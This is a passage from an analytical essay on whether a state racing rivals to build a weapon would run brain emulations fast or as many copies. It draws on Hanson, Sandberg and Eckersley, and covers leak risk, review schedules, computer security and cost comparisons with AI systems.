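Finishing sooner matters more in some projects than in others. Hanson thinks owners will be tempted to use faster emulations when rival projects are racing each other, or when a project would last a large part of the economy's doubling time. He adds that something other than thinking speed may limit how quickly a project can finish, as building and testing do in weapons research.

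Speed also matters because an offensive technology is most valuable before anyone has a defence against it, as Sandberg points out in his 2018 review of fast computing. Suppose a rival will have a defence against the software weapon in three years, whatever the state does. At a thousand times human speed, the state could use the weapon for 2.9 years before then. At five times human speed, it would have 11 months. At human speed, the rival would have its defence seven years before the weapon was ready.

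Sandberg also notes that the risk of a leak grows with wall-clock time. If the software project has a two per cent chance of leaking each month, its chance of staying secret until the end is 98 per cent at a thousand times human speed, 60 per cent at five times and nine per cent at human speed. The real monthly risk would also depend on the mode, because a thousand copies in many data centres would need more technicians and guards than one emulation in one building, and any of these people could leak the secret.

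Hanson gives speed much less credit as a source of wealth. His chapter on growth lists among its "myths" the idea that an emulation economy would grow faster because emulations can think faster. He expects rapid growth mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. His view of speed is easy to believe when the amount of hardware is fixed, since the same computers supply the same amount of labour whether they run one fast worker or a thousand slow ones. An economy also needs buildings, machines and energy, which faster thought doesn't produce directly.

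Hanson's view doesn't usually carry over to a race. An economy gains little from having a particular invention in January rather than December, because it will use the invention for decades. But if a state's rival will catch up in June, having a weapon in January gives the state a five-month lead, and having it in December gives it none. In the portfolio example, both modes produce 1,000 designs in the first year, but only the fast emulation's owner has any tested weapons by the end of it. Hanson's view does hold for a race if physical work takes up most of the project, because factories then limit the pace of both the economy and the weapons programme.

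### What copies offer instead

A state that isn't sure how to build a weapon can have different copies try different approaches. If ten approaches each have an independent 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. When each test takes two years, trying the approaches one after another would take too long.

Ten copies aren't necessarily needed, because one emulation at a thousand times human speed could design all ten weapons in turn and send them for testing together. Copies help if they are less easily discouraged by an earlier failure than a single emulation is, but emulations of different people would help more in either mode.

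Copies have a similar advantage in supervising tests, and again it is smaller than it first appears. One emulation at a thousand times human speed could divide its time among a thousand tests and give each as much attention as a human-speed copy could. But it would have to switch between tests constantly, while each copy could stay with one test, get to know the equipment and work with the human technicians.

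Oversight can change which mode finishes first. If officials pause each emulation for an hour-long review after every subjective week, the software project takes eight months with one emulation at a thousand times human speed and 2.2 years with 200 copies at five times. If they review after every subjective day, the fast emulation takes 4.3 years and the copies take 2.5. The fast emulation also has to stop for reviews during the work that the copies would divide among themselves, whereas officials can review many copies at once. Keeping up with the 200 copies on the daily schedule would take about 35 people on duty at all times.

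A government that insisted on daily reviews would therefore choose copies, even though the case for speed is otherwise stronger for this project than for any of the others. A government that accepted weekly reviews would choose speed, but its officials would be approving a week's work at a time from a weapons designer they could barely follow.

Depending on one machine is also dangerous in wartime. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that a few big bombs could destroy the entire emulated population in the megacities Hanson imagines. A project running at a thousand times human speed on one machine would be even more concentrated. A state with ten human-speed emulations at ten sites would lose only a tenth of its thinking capacity if a rival destroyed one site. A saved copy of the fast emulation could survive elsewhere, but it would run far more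 slowly without a second machine of the same size.

### Conflict and computer security

An enemy could also take over the machines without bombing them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) suggest that the risk of catastrophe depends in large part on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

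Stolen computing matters so much because the thief can use it to run more emulations. Suppose one state has hardware for ten emulations at human speed and its rival has hardware for five. If the rival secretly takes over enough of the first state's hardware to run two, the first state has eight left and the rival has seven. The rival would gain even more by copying a trained emulation's file, since it would then have an expert on the first state's weapon without scanning or training anybody. An intruder could also erase emulations, or alter them so that they made mistakes in their work.

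Neither mode is clearly safer against intruders. Copies in many data centres give an intruder more places to break in. A single fast emulation has fewer points of entry, but an intruder who gets in has access to the whole project. If the emulation can watch its own systems, it has 17 subjective hours to respond to a one-minute attack.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because computers would then be slower and its effects more gradual. A state with slow computers could run only a few emulations near human speed, so its rivals would have time to respond. With fast computers, the software weapon in the first example would be ready in 37 days, which is hardly enough time to arrange a negotiation. A rival who knew this might attack before the project finished.

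Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* gives some idea of how much hardware there might be when emulation first becomes possible. He generated 100,000 possible futures with different dates for the three things an emulation requires: enough computing power, a way to scan a brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Computing power arrived last in 56 per cent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in eight per cent.

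If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation costs between a million and a billion dollars to run in real time, because a project starts as soon as anyone can afford it. The owner then has little hardware to spare for either speed or copies. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers will have kept improving, and a million dollars might buy hundreds of emulations or far more. Sandberg notes that the spare hardware could instead run very fast emulations, with their speed limited by how far the hardware allows a brain to be divided among processors. The first state would have anything like the choice between a thousand copies and a thousandfold speedup only in this second case. If scanning is the obstacle, the copies may also come from very few people and so share the same weaknesses.

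He warns that these results call for great caution because most of the inputs are his own guesses. The division into cases is more useful than the percentages. It suggests that the choice matters most when emulation arrives unexpectedly, which is also when governments would be least prepared.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that emulation may be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start, though they consider this prediction weaker. They think openness makes emulation safer if computers can be kept secure and more dangerous if they can't, and they lean towards developing emulation with open science and open-source software. A state that wanted to use emulation for a secret weapon would have strong reason to keep its methods secret, since publishing them would end its lead.

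### Whether AI systems would do the work instead

All of these cases assume that emulation is the best use of the hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that it wouldn't be. The essay estimates that the world will have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them could run about 50 emulations, at $40,000 an hour each. If the emulations ran at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, which is 40 times the cost of a senior human expert. At human speed, it would cost 200 times as much.

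The $8,000 estimate for an hour of thought is probably too low. On the corrected processing estimate, 20,000 chips reach only 1.9 times human speed, which would raise the cost to about $21,600.

The same chips could run many AI systems. The essay assumes that one running instance of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s, and that future models might need 100 or more.

| Use of a million H100-class chips | Chips for each | Number running at once | Rent for each per hour |
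|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations | 20,000 | 50 | $40,000 |
| Future AI systems | 100 | 10,000 | $200 |
| Leading AI systems, higher estimate | 16 | 62,500 | $32 |
| Leading AI systems, lower estimate | 8 | 125,000 | $16 |

An emulated researcher would therefore have to be worth at least 200 AI systems, even if each system needed 100 chips. The essay gives a more extreme comparison for a 2,000-word memo. A leading model can write one for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost about a million times as much. This exaggerates the difference, because the model's price covers only the words of the memo, and a model working on a hard problem also writes out long reasoning before it answers. Even if the reasoning were a hundred times as long as the memo, the emulation would still cost about ten thousand times as much.

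AI would probably also be available first. Hanson assumed in his book that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. He based this on the rate of progress at the time, but AI has since advanced too quickly for the assumption to be safe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with help from human-level AI, working out the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on a mouse another 2 to 4, and scanning a human 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months if nothing goes seriously wrong.

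A state that got human-level AI a year or two before its rival could therefore spend most of its lead making an emulation, when its AI systems could have been working on the weapon.

Developing emulation first might not avoid this. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that building a whole brain emulation requires building partial ones first, which AI developers could use to make their systems more capable. If that is right, a state pursuing emulation might give itself, or its rivals, better AI before it had an emulated scientist.

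Emulations might still be worth their price if the state needed a particular person, such as an experienced weapons designer who knows much that their reports leave out. This advantage shrinks once the AI systems have done their own experiments, and it disappears if the designer is alive and willing to answer questions for a modest fee.

The essay also disputes the idea that a government could trust the emulation of a loyal official more than an AI system whose aims it couldn't check. Researchers can examine an AI system's internal states and test it extensively, but they would know much less about how a person would behave after being copied into a computer. Small errors in the emulation's learning rules could change its personality the way long-term drug use does, and the government would then have given a weapons project to someone who only resembled the official it trusted.

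The economic argument would be much weaker if emulations became cheaper to run. The essay cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the brain's intellectual work. An emulation that needed only this much would use the processing power of about 15 H100s, roughly the same as one of today's leading AI systems. Engineers might get closer to that figure by training a smaller neural network to imitate a full emulation. They would have to show that it still learned and reasoned like the original person over months of work, and djbinder doubts they could do so in a reasonable time.

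The essay's best case for emulation is a world that has agreed to stop developing advanced AI. A state couldn't legally use AI systems for its research there, but it might be free to use emulated people. However, the agreement would probably have to restrict large collections of chips, and a project that needs 20,000 chips for each emulation would be hard to hide or exempt.

A government would more likely use AI systems and emulations together. The AI systems could do the calculations, write the software and explore alternative designs, while an emulated expert made the few decisions that the government wanted a person to make. The AI systems would then do most of the work that could otherwise be divided among many copies of the expert. Thousands of AI systems might be waiting for each of the expert's decisions, so the government would have good reason to run one or two emulations as fast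 as the hardware allowed, and little use for ten at human speed.
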